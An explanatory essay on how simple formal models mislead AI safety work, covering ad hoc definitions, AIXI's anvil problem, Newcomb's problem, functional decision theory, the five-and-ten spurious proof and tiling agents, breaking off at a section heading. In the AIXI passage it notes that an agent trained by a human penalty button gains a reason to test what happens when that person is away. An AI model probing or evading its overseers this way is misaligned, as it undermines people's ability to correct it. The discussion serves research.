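# When the easiest formal model of an AI safety problem misleads the practical solution

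## How a correct formal model can answer the wrong question

A formal model is a set of mathematical objects and rules that represents a problem first described in ordinary words. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, build such models for much the same reasons as economists and ecologists do. Once a phrase like "a good decision" has an exact definition, researchers can prove things about it and compute with it, and two people who seemed to agree may discover that they meant different things. "Formalisation" means both the act of replacing the informal problem with a model and the model itself.

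Researchers call a model tractable when it is simple enough to prove or compute things about. They usually start with a tractable model, often because they couldn't start otherwise. This is mostly harmless, but occasionally the model leaves out what mattered. Every theorem about the model is true, but people apply the results to a practical design where they don't hold. In AI safety, the known cases come mainly from decision theory (the study of how an agent should make choices) and from attempts to write down what an AI system should value.

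### Objects, assumptions and a criterion

Anyone who formalises a problem must choose the objects in the model, the assumptions about how they behave, and the criterion for comparing solutions. Simon's Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes a company whose orders fluctuate unpredictably. It can keep production and employment steady by holding buffer stocks, but stocks cost money. The objects here are production, employment, stocks and sales, and the criterion is low average cost. In its general form this is a dynamic programming problem, in which each decision changes the options for the next, and such problems often require too much computation to solve. So Simon and three colleagues assumed that all the costs are quadratic, which roughly means that they grow with the square of the distance from some ideal level. The best decision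 rule is then a simple linear formula, and the planner needs only the expected value of future sales and can ignore how widely sales might vary around it.

Quadratic costs are an idealisation, an assumption that modellers know is false but adopt because it simplifies the model. Simon acknowledged that the resulting rule is optimal in the simplified world but at best satisfactory in the real one.

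Suppose a firm will sell either 50 or 150 units, with equal chance. Each unsold unit costs 1 and each missing unit costs 9. A planner who assumes a quadratic penalty on the gap between stock and sales will stock the average, 100 units. Half the time the firm is then 50 units short, at a cost of 450, and half the time it has 50 left over, at a cost of 50, so the average cost is 250. Stocking 150 would have reduced the average cost to 50. The planner's algebra is correct, but a quadratic penalty is the same for a shortage and a surplus of equal size, while for this firm the shortage costs nine times as much.

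Four terms recur below. Expected utility, the usual criterion in decision theory, assigns each outcome a number for how good it is and scores an action by the average of those numbers, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. Simon thought the idea had clarified a great deal, but that people and computers usually lack the computing power to act on it. A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation, such as the company's linear formula. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and training, the automatic adjustment of an AI system, is meant to make that number large. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what is really wanted, as exam marks do for understanding.

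An error in any of the three choices differs in kind from an error in a proof. *Rigour from rules* (Landsman, 2025) traces the rigour of mathematical physics to rules of inference and to definitions that give concepts such as space and time a precise meaning. A careful reader can find a step that breaks a rule of inference, but rereading the proof won't show that a definition misses the intended concept, because every theorem still follows.

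*Definitions Definitions Do We Need Them* (2010), an essay on mathematical practice, gives a small example of this. Call a prime number p special if p, p + 2 and p + 4 are all prime. The definition is clear, and one could prove correct theorems about special primes for years. But one of those three numbers is always divisible by 3, so the only special prime is 3. The flaw is easy to spot in this case. More worryingly, the essay points out that definitions influence which theorems people try to prove, so a bad one can direct a field's research for a long time before anybody asks whether it captures the intended property.

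### Zero correlation and a leaking secret

A less obvious case comes from the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth) in *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*. His fable is set in the early twentieth century, when people want to measure how much information one variable carries about another. The statistician Karl Pearson proposes the square of his correlation coefficient, which has sensible properties. It is zero if there is no information, and if it equals one, either variable tells you everything about the other. It is also symmetric and easy to calculate. Engineers at Bell Telephone then have to build a secure line for the military, on which a visible signal Y must reveal nothing about a secret message X. They design the system so that X and Y have zero correlation, but the enemy can still read the messages.

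Three possible messages are enough to show how. Let X be −1, 0 or 1, each with probability 1/3, and let the signal be Y = X². Correlation is the covariance of the two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations, and the covariance is

$$E[XY]-E[X]\,E[Y]=\frac{(-1)+0+1}{3}-0\times\frac{2}{3}=0.$$

So the correlation is exactly zero and the design passes. Now count the information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Before the enemy sees the signal, their uncertainty about X is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. If they then see Y = 0, which happens a third of the time, they know that X is 0 and no uncertainty remains. If they see Y = 1, X is −1 or 1 with equal chance, which leaves one bit. The uncertainty that remains is on average 2/3 of a bit, so

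$$I(X;Y)=\log_2 3-\tfrac{2}{3}\approx 0.918\ \text{bits}.$$

In the fable, Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, supplies this quantity, which is the mutual information of X and Y. In practical terms, an enemy who could guess the message one time in three can now guess it two times in three.

The engineers made a small logical error. Pearson's list includes the guarantee that no information means zero correlation, but they needed the false converse, that zero correlation means no information. *Quantifying statistical dependence* gives the standard warning that two variables can be uncorrelated without being independent. Variables are independent when the probability of each pair of values is the product of their separate probabilities. In the example, X = 0 and Y = 0 occur together with probability 1/3, but the product of their separate probabilities is 1/9.

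The slip is also hard to catch by testing if the tests use the usual convenient distribution. *Correlation and Mutual Information* (Krafft, 2013) works through the case where X and Y are jointly normal (a two-variable bell curve). Mutual information then depends only on the correlation ρ. It equals $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each), and is zero exactly when ρ is zero. An engineer who tested the design on normally distributed signals would therefore find that the easy measure works perfectly.

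### Proxies, and definitions that arguments single out

Wentworth uses the fable to draw a general distinction between proxies and true definitions. Correlation is a proxy for information. It tracks information in ordinary cases but fails when somebody searches hard for the exceptions, as an enemy codebreaker does. Mutual information, he says, is a true definition. His test for a true definition is whether the arguments for a measure single it out or would support many others equally well.

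The arguments given for Pearson's measure don't single it out. They equally support another measure, the squared correlation between e^X and e^Y. Like Pearson's, it is zero when there is no information, implies full information when it equals one, and is symmetric. In the three-message example it is about 0.07 rather than 0, so it would have detected the information there, though it would miss information between other pairs of variables. Shannon's argument leaves almost no such freedom. The quantity he wants is the average number of bits a sender saves in communicating X when the receiver already knows Y, and with a couple of approximations, only one formula gives it. If sound reasons allow only one definition, that definition should also have the other properties people expect of the concept. There is little reason to expect properties beyond those on the list from an ad hoc definition,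 which a researcher picks for convenience from the many that the reasons allow.

This argument seems right, but it doesn't make the definition right for every purpose. Mutual information doesn't measure the effort needed to extract the information. Much practical encryption is secure only because real attackers lack the computing power to recover the message, so requiring zero mutual information is stricter than the engineers need. Mutual information also doesn't reflect how close a guess is to the true value. For a number drawn at random from 1 to 10, learning whether it is odd or even is worth one bit, and so is learning whether it is above five. If the number is a height, only the second fact helps someone decide how tall a ladder to bring.

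Sensible requirements can also fail to determine a single measure. The ecologist Richard Levins, in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), wanted a number for niche breadth, the range of conditions a species uses. One requirement was that when two populations of equal breadth and no overlap merge, their breadths add up. He found two formulas that met his requirements, one based on Shannon's entropy and the other on a sum of squared proportions. They gave different rankings for fruit flies he had collected in Puerto Rico. *Drosophila melanogaster* scores 14.4 on the entropy measure, against 13.9 for an unnamed species of the *tripunctata* group; on the other measure it scores 10.5 against 12.0. Levins declined to call either the true measure and recommended reporting both. A reader shown only one would not have seen that the ranking depended on the choice of formula.

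### Two traps, and why people walk into them

None of this is hard to understand, yet a trained researcher can still settle for an ad hoc definition. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in theoretical computer science, has described two traps from his own experience that help explain why. He worked on deconfusion, research that aims to make a vague concept clear enough to reason about reliably.

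A researcher can end up studying a definition instead of the concept it was meant to capture. Informal arguments can fall apart when a colleague questions a term, so the researcher, wanting the security of a proof, rushes to write down a formula and explores its properties without checking that it fits the original idea. Shimi gave himself as the example. He had published a formal account of goal-directedness, roughly the degree to which a system's behaviour aims at something, and Wentworth pointed out that it had this fault. Their exchange led to Wentworth's essay on ad hoc definitions.

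The other trap is to judge the formalisation by mathematical standards such as sophistication, elegance and generality. Shimi thinks most good formal work needs only basic objects like graphs and probability distributions, with a possible exception for infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty that uses heavier mathematics. He worries more about elegance, because losing a crucial detail of the concept counts against a model however elegant it is. Such a model may still serve as a simplified version, as long as people remember what is missing.

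This is one researcher's testimony, with no count of how often people fall into either trap. Shimi addresses it to people from mathematics and computer science, and thinks philosophers and most social scientists may need the opposite push, towards more formal models. As a remedy, he and Wentworth both recommend going back to the uses that made the concept worth defining.

The complaint about standards long predates AI safety. In *The Future of Data Analysis*, Tukey (1962) made it about his own field, statistics. He observed that nobody in pure mathematics criticises an assumption for failing to match anything outside mathematics, and that mathematics has gained from this freedom. He thought the same habit was dangerous in any other field. In his best-known maxim, he preferred an approximate answer to the right question, even if the question is vague, to "an exact answer to the wrong question,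 which can always be made precise."

Tukey was thinking of a particular exact answer, the proof that certain standard statistical methods are the best possible for data that follow the normal distribution exactly. Real measurements often include some wild values, and Tukey cites a colleague's experience that these make up about 10% of engineering data. Suppose their standard deviation is three times that of the rest. Their variance is then nine times as large, so the wild tenth contributes 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and the rest contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Half of the total variance comes from a tenth of the data, and methods that are optimal for normal data can lose much of their efficiency. Tukey accepted optimisation as guidance but objected to treating its result as the answer. Students of calculus work out which shape has the least surface for its volume, and nobody complains that milk bottles are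 neither spheres nor cylinders, because everyone takes the result as guidance.

### What a simple model has to give up

Researchers have to simplify, so they must choose what to sacrifice. Levins considered a realistic model of a community of interacting and evolving species and estimated that it might take 100 simultaneous partial differential equations. There would be too many quantities to measure, some of which would take a lifetime each. Even good computers couldn't solve the equations, and if a solution did come out, nobody could make sense of it.

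Modellers want generality, realism and precision, but Levins held that no manageable model can maximize all three. Fishery biologists gave up generality to get exact predictions about particular stocks. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism. They wrote general equations with exact solutions, knew that the equations were wrong, and hoped that the errors would cancel out or stay small. Levins preferred to give up precision and predict only that one quantity would be larger than another.

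The philosophers Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober later objected that these properties cannot always vary independently, so no trade-off is necessary. *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2022) defends Levins against them. Levins himself replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993) that he had never denied that a poor model can improve in all three respects at once. He had claimed only that past some point a gain in one requires a loss in another. His argument that the same model can be realistic for one question and unrealistic for another is more useful here. Early geneticists assumed that natural selection acts with constant strength. That assumption was good enough for finding out whether weak selection could change a population at all, but it became a serious distortion once people asked what a changing environment does. Adding detail can even make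 a model less realistic. A model of plant growth with a variable for "nutrients" is crude but fair, whereas one that lists only zinc and magnesium implies that nitrogen doesn't matter.

Simon argued that a manager can find the optimal solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory one for a more realistic world, and that neither approach is better in general. He criticised the idea, which he attributed to the economist Milton Friedman, that unrealistic assumptions do a theory no harm as long as its predictions are good enough. Friedman's example was the law of falling bodies, which ignores air resistance. Simon answered that the law works well in exactly those conditions where ignoring the air is realistic. On his account, an idealisation is safe within some range of conditions, and its user needs to know that range.

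### What could show that a model misleads

Every model leaves things out, so faulting one requires evidence that its mismatch with reality changed a practical conclusion, and preferably that an available alternative would have done better.

Levins checked results without new data by treating the same problem with several models that make different simplifications and seeing whether the result survived. *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006) takes this use of multiple idealised models to be the core of his essay. One claim that failed the check was that species which multiply faster have smaller average populations. It follows from the standard equation for population growth, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where x is the population, r its rate of increase and K the number that the environment can support. But in that equation a high r also speeds up the crash whenever the population exceeds K, which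 nobody intended when defining r. Subtracting a term px for losses to predators from outside can reverse the result, because the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. Agreement among models is weaker evidence than disagreement, since the models may all share a false assumption.

A paradox is another sign of trouble that researchers can find by reasoning alone. They apply the model's rules correctly and get advice that almost everyone rejects. Tukey thought one merit of optimisation was that an intuitively unsound optimum gives people a reason to re-examine their criterion. A paradox shows that the model and the informal concept differ in at least one case, but that case may not matter in practice, and a defender of the model can always accept the strange advice and blame intuition.

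Some theorems are about misspecification, a mismatch between a method's assumptions and the facts. They show how bad the consequences can get when the mismatch takes a stated form. These results cover whole classes of cases, but the description of the mismatch is itself a formal model, open to all the same questions.

Controlled experiments can go further because the experimenter changes the proxy or the simplifying assumption, holds everything else fixed, and measures the effect on what people actually wanted. This requires an independent measure of what they wanted, which in a laboratory is often only a better proxy. Deployed systems avoid this problem because the damage falls on real users, but they differ in so many ways that it can be hard to attribute a failure to the formal model. Researchers' own accounts, like Shimi's, are the weakest evidence of cause and effect and suffer from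 hindsight, but they are nearly the only evidence of why someone chose the easy model.

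## Paradoxes in decision theory when the agent is modelled as outside its world

The simplest formal model of a decision consists of an agent, a list of actions and a fixed function f. The agent feeds an action a into the function, and out comes a number for how good the result is. The agent then picks

$$\underset{a}{\operatorname{arg\,max}}\ f(a),$$

the action for which that number is largest. If the results are uncertain, f(a) is the expected utility of the action. Simon's production planner fits this model, and so does a chess program, since the rules of chess stay the same whatever goes on inside the program.

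Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare an agent modelled as outside its world to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pictures. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Their second character, Emmy, is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the world she is trying to change. Her one environment contains her, and the action she takes is another fact about it, so she has no function to feed actions into. She is smaller than her environment, so she can't hold a complete model of it, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her.

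Every real agent is part of the world it acts in. A model that places the agent outside its world still works for most purposes, but it runs into difficulty when the world can damage the agent, when someone in the world can predict it, or when it can work out its own choice in advance.

### AIXI and the anvil

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a definition of the ideal agent for an unknown environment, assuming unlimited computing power. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) represents the agent and the environment as two computers joined by two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, and the environment writes observations and rewards on the other. Each computer also has a working tape that the other cannot access.

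AIXI treats every program q that might be producing its observations as a hypothesis. A program that is ℓ(q) bits long gets the weight 2^−ℓ(q), so short programs count for more, and AIXI discards any program whose output disagrees with what it has seen. If only two programs survived, one of 10 bits and one of 12, their weights would be 1/1024 and 1/4096, and AIXI would give them probabilities of 80% and 20%. At step k it chooses

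$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that, when run on the computer U, would produce a given series of observations o and rewards r in response to a given series of actions. The square bracket contains the total reward from now until the final step m. The alternating sums average over what the environment might send back, and the maxima between them select the best action at each later step.

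No computer can carry out this calculation, and Hutter called this the model's major drawback. His restricted version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to length l that run for at most time t per step, but it still takes time of order t·2^l, which for l = 100 is already about 10^30 times t. AIXI is still mathematically tractable. Its definition takes one line, and researchers can prove, for instance, that under some assumptions it does reasonably well in every computable environment. Hutter thought there were strong arguments that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

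The later maxima cause the problem because they make AIXI evaluate its current action on the assumption that it will still be there to take the best available action at every future step. No program q can contradict this assumption, because programs can only send observations and rewards. *Anvil Problem*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's conclusion that either version of the agent would eventually crush itself with an anvil out of curiosity.

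AIXI wouldn't necessarily drop an anvil on its own computer. Some of its programs describe a world in which the anvil falls, the screen goes dark and the reward is zero ever after. If those programs had enough weight, AIXI would leave the anvil alone. But it can't represent the reason for doing so, which is that the anvil would crush the physical machine that computes its choices. A person who sees an anvil crush somebody else's computer can infer that it would crush hers too. AIXI has to learn the danger as an unexplained pattern in its observations, and the experiment that would teach it this pattern would destroy the machine.

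Hutter had noticed part of this. He pointed out that a robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly flat and then stop for good, which leaves it too little time to learn about batteries. He concluded that such a robot needs some built-in ability to survive, just as animals have reflexes and some have a protected childhood.

Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* tests several patches in a dialogue with a fictional defender of the model. The defender first suggests a scanner that lets the agent observe its own transistors. Bensinger answers that the agent would predict the scanner's readings correctly and still be certain that its future actions will follow from intact memories, because the formula defines them that way. The defender then suggests that a human trainer lower the reward whenever the agent approaches danger. This teaches the agent only about dangers the trainer recognises,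 and small penalties for approaching a cliff don't rule out a large reward at the bottom. Once the agent notices that the penalties come from a person with a button, it also has a reason to find out what happens when that person is away.

None of this shows that a trained agent would behave badly in familiar surroundings. People who believed in an immaterial soul mostly kept away from cliffs, though they had the help of pain and fear, which are roughly what Hutter recommended building into an agent. *Anvil Problem* also mentions an argument that the problem may be solved in practice by defining AIXI's behaviour more carefully for histories that contain actions it wouldn't have chosen. In this argument, the agent recomputes what it should have done at each past step and compares this with what it saw its body do. If engineers interfere harmlessly with its hardware, the mismatch is evidence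 that physical events can override its choices, and the agent might generalise this to anvils.

A more basic obstacle is that AIXI isn't computable, whereas the environments it considers are, at least in the sense that a program can approximate their probabilities from below. A world that contains AIXI is therefore not among AIXI's hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of two AIXI agents in one world. Each is part of the other's environment, so neither has the true environment among its hypotheses. Some guarantees still hold. If an agent initially gives a hypothesis weight 2^−10, its predictions will never score more than 10 bits worse in total than that hypothesis, whatever the true environment is. But as Demski and Garrabrant note, the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses.

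The obvious repair is to treat the agent's actions as part of the world it predicts. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analysed an agent that predicts its actions and observations as a single sequence. They proved that it can fail in one of the simplest possible environments, which just sends each action back. For some sequences of actions, the probability the agent assigns to the correct responses shrinks to zero. However, the proof relies on an adversary choosing the actions, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever produce such a sequence itself. In deterministic environments, rescaling the agent's probabilities to sum to one removes the failure.

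Wyeth and Hutter prefer a different repair, reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses can use a special oracle. This puts the agent at the same level of computability as the worlds it considers, so its hypotheses can again include the true one. The agent still needs unlimited computing power, and it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself. Ring and Orseau went further in removing the boundary between agent and world. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, they modelled AIXI-like agents whose code the environment can read and rewrite. In a later model of theirs, the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter think this later model may cover every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

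### Newcomb's problem

Other agents may know enough about an embedded agent to predict it. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969. A clear box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the agent chose, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to take only that box. Suppose she predicts correctly with probability p, whichever choice people make.

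One way to compare the options is to condition on the action, that is, to ask how much money people who make each choice can expect:

$$E[\text{one box}]=1{,}000{,}000\,p,$$

$$E[\text{two boxes}]=1{,}000\,p+1{,}001{,}000\,(1-p)=1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p)+1{,}000.$$

Taking one box has the higher expected value when 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005, where p is the probability that the predictor is right, so she only has to be slightly better than chance. If she is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000.

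The other way is to hold the contents of the opaque box fixed. Let q be the probability that it contains the million. Taking only the opaque box is worth $1,000,000q, and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 for every value of q, and the calculation doesn't use p.

Both calculations are correct. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, trace the disagreement to one symbol in the definition of expected utility:

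$$\mathcal{EU}(a)=\sum_{j}P(a\hookrightarrow o_j;\,x)\;\mathcal{U}(o_j).$$

Here x is what the agent has observed, U(o) is the utility of outcome o, and the hooked arrow means "if I did a, the outcome would be o". The formula doesn't specify how to calculate the probability of that statement. An evidential decision theorist uses the conditional probability of the outcome given the action, and so takes one box. A causal decision theorist imagines changing only the action and its effects. Since the action doesn't affect what is in the box, the causal decision theorist takes both boxes.

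The simple model doesn't require a choice between these readings, because f already gives a result for every action. The choice doesn't matter in most real decisions either. The two theories agree whenever the action causes everything that correlates with it. A predictor breaks this condition because her prediction correlates with the action but isn't caused by it.

### The case for two boxes

Some people take both boxes, despite the comparison of $990,000 with $11,000, because the predictor has left and nothing the agent does now can add or remove a million dollars. A friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever she saw. If the opaque box is empty, a person who took both gets $1,000 instead of nothing, so it makes little sense to tell her that she chose badly.

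Causal decision theorists also point to a parallel case in which almost everybody agrees with them, the smoking lesion problem from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself is harmless. The pleasure of smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose for simplicity that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Conditioning on the action, a person who refrains can expect $990,000 and a person who smokes can expect $11,000, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem. But refraining does not remove the lesion. Causal decision theorists argue that if it is silly to give up smoking because abstainers tend to be healthy, it is equally silly to leave $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem because people who do so tend to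 be rich.

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers do end up richer. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, who credit the philosopher James Joyce, the standard explanation is that the predictor has arranged to reward irrational people. One can set up a scenario that rewards any rule, including always taking the option that comes first in the alphabet.

The philosopher David Lewis showed that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. The twins sit in separate rooms, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other with nothing. Neither twin's choice affects the other's, so each gets $1,000 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect and get $1,000 instead of the $1,000,000 each would get if both cooperated.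 Two copies of a program can be in this position, even though humans don't have exact psychological twins.

Awkwardly for this position, a causal decision theorist would gladly sign a contract to take one box if she could do so before the prediction, because signing then would influence what the predictor does. Without a contract, she takes both. Some defenders, including Joyce, accept that a rational agent can have good reason to prevent herself from making a later choice that would also be rational.

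### Functional decision theory and its missing definition

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion problem. A causal decision theorist would sign a contract to take only one box if she were offered it before the prediction, but she would refuse a contract against smoking because it wouldn't improve her chance of survival. They attribute the difference to the predictor having an accurate model of how the agent decides, which a lesion lacks.

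"Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" compares the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, both display 7336. An agent who follows functional decision theory likewise treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function, and asks which output would have the best results. When she imagines a different output, she imagines it everywhere the function is computed, including inside the predictor's model of her. So she takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with her twin in the prisoner's dilemma. She also smokes in the smoking lesion problem, because the lesion doesn't compute anything about her.

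The theory differs from both its rivals in Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the promise, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether it is sincere. Dying counts as a loss of $1,000,000. On arrival, causal and evidential decision theorists both see nothing to gain by paying. They know this about themselves in the desert, so they can't promise sincerely, and the driver usually leaves them there. A person who won't pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. A person who will pay, as the theory recommends, has an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $10,990.

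| Theory | What changes when the agent imagines another choice | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Hitchhiker in the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Everything correlated with the action | One box | Refrain | Refuse to pay |
| Causal | The action and its effects | Two boxes | Smoke | Refuse to pay |
| Functional | The output of the decision procedure and whatever depends on it | One box | Smoke | Pay |

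In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor puts the million in the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 even on seeing the million. By the same reasoning, functional decision theorists leave the $1,000, which most people find odd. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, arguing that people inclined to take both boxes will nearly always find the second one empty.

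A related proposal, updateless decision theory, recommends doing whatever one's earlier self would have committed to, so the agent in effect chooses a policy instead of a single action. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the benefit with a card game. Alice gets a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If she has a low card, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 in those rounds, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. But updateless decision theory requires the earlier self to have foreseen every situation that could arise, which an agent much smaller than its world can't do.

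Philosophers including Wolfgang Schwarz and William MacAskill have criticised functional decision theory. One serious criticism is that the theory's central counterfactual has no formal definition, which its inventors, Yudkowsky and Soares, largely concede. To compare two outputs, the agent has to suppose that her decision function returns something it doesn't. For a given input, that is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 having a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares first write the theory with an operator that updates the agent's beliefs as if some logical statement were true, then admit that it's "not clear how to define" it. They instead assume that somebody has given the agent a graph showing which things depend on which mathematical facts. They don't know how to construct such a graph, or even whether existing methods for causal graphs allow a satisfactory one.

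They consider this a technical problem more than a philosophical one, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and ordinary people can think about how others predict them. These examples show that such reasoning can be useful, but they don't settle the hard cases. For example, a predictor might know nothing about how anyone reasons and just look up which university they attended, which happens to give the right answer 99% of the time. It is unclear whether she is like the other calculator or like the lesion. The payoffs are the same in either case, but the theory's recommendation depends on which arrows somebody has drawn in the graph. Causal decision theory needs a graph too, but the computer scientist Judea Pearl has developed an account of how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment.

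### The five-and-ten problem

Evidential decision theory needs no graph, but it can't evaluate an action that the agent is certain she won't take. The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A. If the agent is certain she won't do A, this is zero divided by zero. An evidential decision theorist who is certain she will take one box therefore can't evaluate taking two, and vice versa.

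For an agent that knows its own program, such certainty is hard to avoid. Demski and Garrabrant show how a choice can go wrong even without a predictor. An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The world is a short program U that returns 10 if the agent A returns 10, and 5 if A returns 5. Each program has access to the other's code. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A returns 5 then U returns x, and if A returns 10 then U returns y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

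If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though one would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10. To see why, let P be the sentence "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof within reach of the search.
2. The agent finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it returns 5.
3. U therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
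4. The agent doesn't return 10. In formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own proof system can establish this, because it has the code of both programs.
6. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that whenever a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.
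7. P is therefore provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent turns down the $10 because it has proved that taking the $10 would give it nothing, and this is true only because it turns down the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, although the reasoning sounds circular. Thinking for longer won't help the agent, since a longer search leads it to the spurious proof.

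As in Newcomb's problem, the error comes from how "if I did this" is formalized. The "if" of formal logic is the easiest for a proof-searching program to use. It works for stating what is the case, but when the agent doesn't take an action, every claim about what would happen if it did is true, including the claim that the action would be a disaster.

### Repairs and what they cost

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they rigged the example slightly, since the agent takes the $5 only if it finds a proof and takes the $10 by default. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what each action leads to, shortest proofs first, and take the better option. In this simple world it takes the $10, because the sensible proof is very short. But if U is replaced with a complicated program that always gives the same results, the sensible proof gets longer, while the spurious one need not, because it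 doesn't have to work through the complications. The agent may then find the spurious proof first.

People often propose adding some uncertainty, since no agent can be sure that its hardware will work. Every action then has a probability above zero, which removes the division by zero, but the resulting expected values can still be absurd. Suppose the left road is worth $5, and the right road is worth $10 to a working agent. The agent is sure it will go left unless a cosmic ray scrambles its circuits, and a scrambled agent ends up with nothing. The agent therefore expects $0 if it goes right, so it goes left.

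A more robust repair, epsilon-exploration, makes the agent actually take each action occasionally, at times it can't predict. Epsilon is the small probability of a random action. If the agent faces similar choices often enough, it learns what the $10 bill is worth. Exploring loses little money when the choice is between two bills, but an agent that tries every action will eventually drop the anvil on itself.

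Exploration also misleads the agent when others react to what it normally does, because trying an action once does not show the results of being disposed to take it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. A single unpredictable theft might go well for the guard, but the interviewer would not hire the sort of person who steals.

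In Newcomb's problem, suppose an agent normally takes one box but occasionally explores by taking both, and the predictor foresees its normal choice but not the exploration. The agent usually gets $1,000,000, but it gets $1,001,000 when it explores, so it concludes from its records that taking both boxes is better by $1,000 and switches. The predictor now leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent usually gets $1,000. When it explores by taking one box, it gets nothing, so two boxes still look better by $1,000. The agent has learned the causal decision theorist's counterfactual from experience, and it normally gets $999,000 less per round than before it switched.

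### What follows for systems that people build

The paradoxes show that the simple model is incomplete. In it, an agent chooses by comparing the results of its actions, but once the agent is part of the world, the model no longer determines what those results are. It needs an added account of what would happen if the agent took each action. Each of the easy additions (conditional probability, causal intervention, logical implication) leads in some case to a choice that many people find hard to accept. People still disagree about which choice is mistaken in Newcomb's problem, but everyone agrees that the agent should take the $10 in the five-and-ten problem.

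The proof doesn't show that an AI system will take the smaller bill, because it depends on an agent that chooses by searching for theorems about its own code, with plenty of time to search. Demski and Garrabrant say they don't imagine future systems working like that, and in most cases they don't connect a puzzle directly to a particular failure in a real system. They present the puzzles as a sign that researchers are thinking about agents with the wrong basic concepts, and they expect the model of an agent outside its world to fit systems less well as those systems become more capable.

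That expectation is a judgement, and they don't try to prove it. They acknowledge that evolution produced human brains without any theory of decision-making, and humans have no trouble taking the $10. Trial and error might likewise lead developers to systems that choose sensibly. Demski and Garrabrant still want a theory because they would like people to be confident about how such systems will behave before relying on them, and a long search can produce a system that works without explaining why it works.

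## A disputed case: proofs that an AI can trust its successor

An AI system that can write a better program to replace itself has to judge the replacement before switching it on. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) tried to formalise this judgement. They worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Their agent "tiles" if it approves successors that resemble it and share its goals, and those successors do the same, repeating the pattern like tiles on a floor. According to the abstract, building the formalism "in the most straightforward way" produces the difficulty that the paper studies. Critics replied that the difficulty comes from building it that way, and that a real AI system need never face it.

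### Why an agent might want proofs

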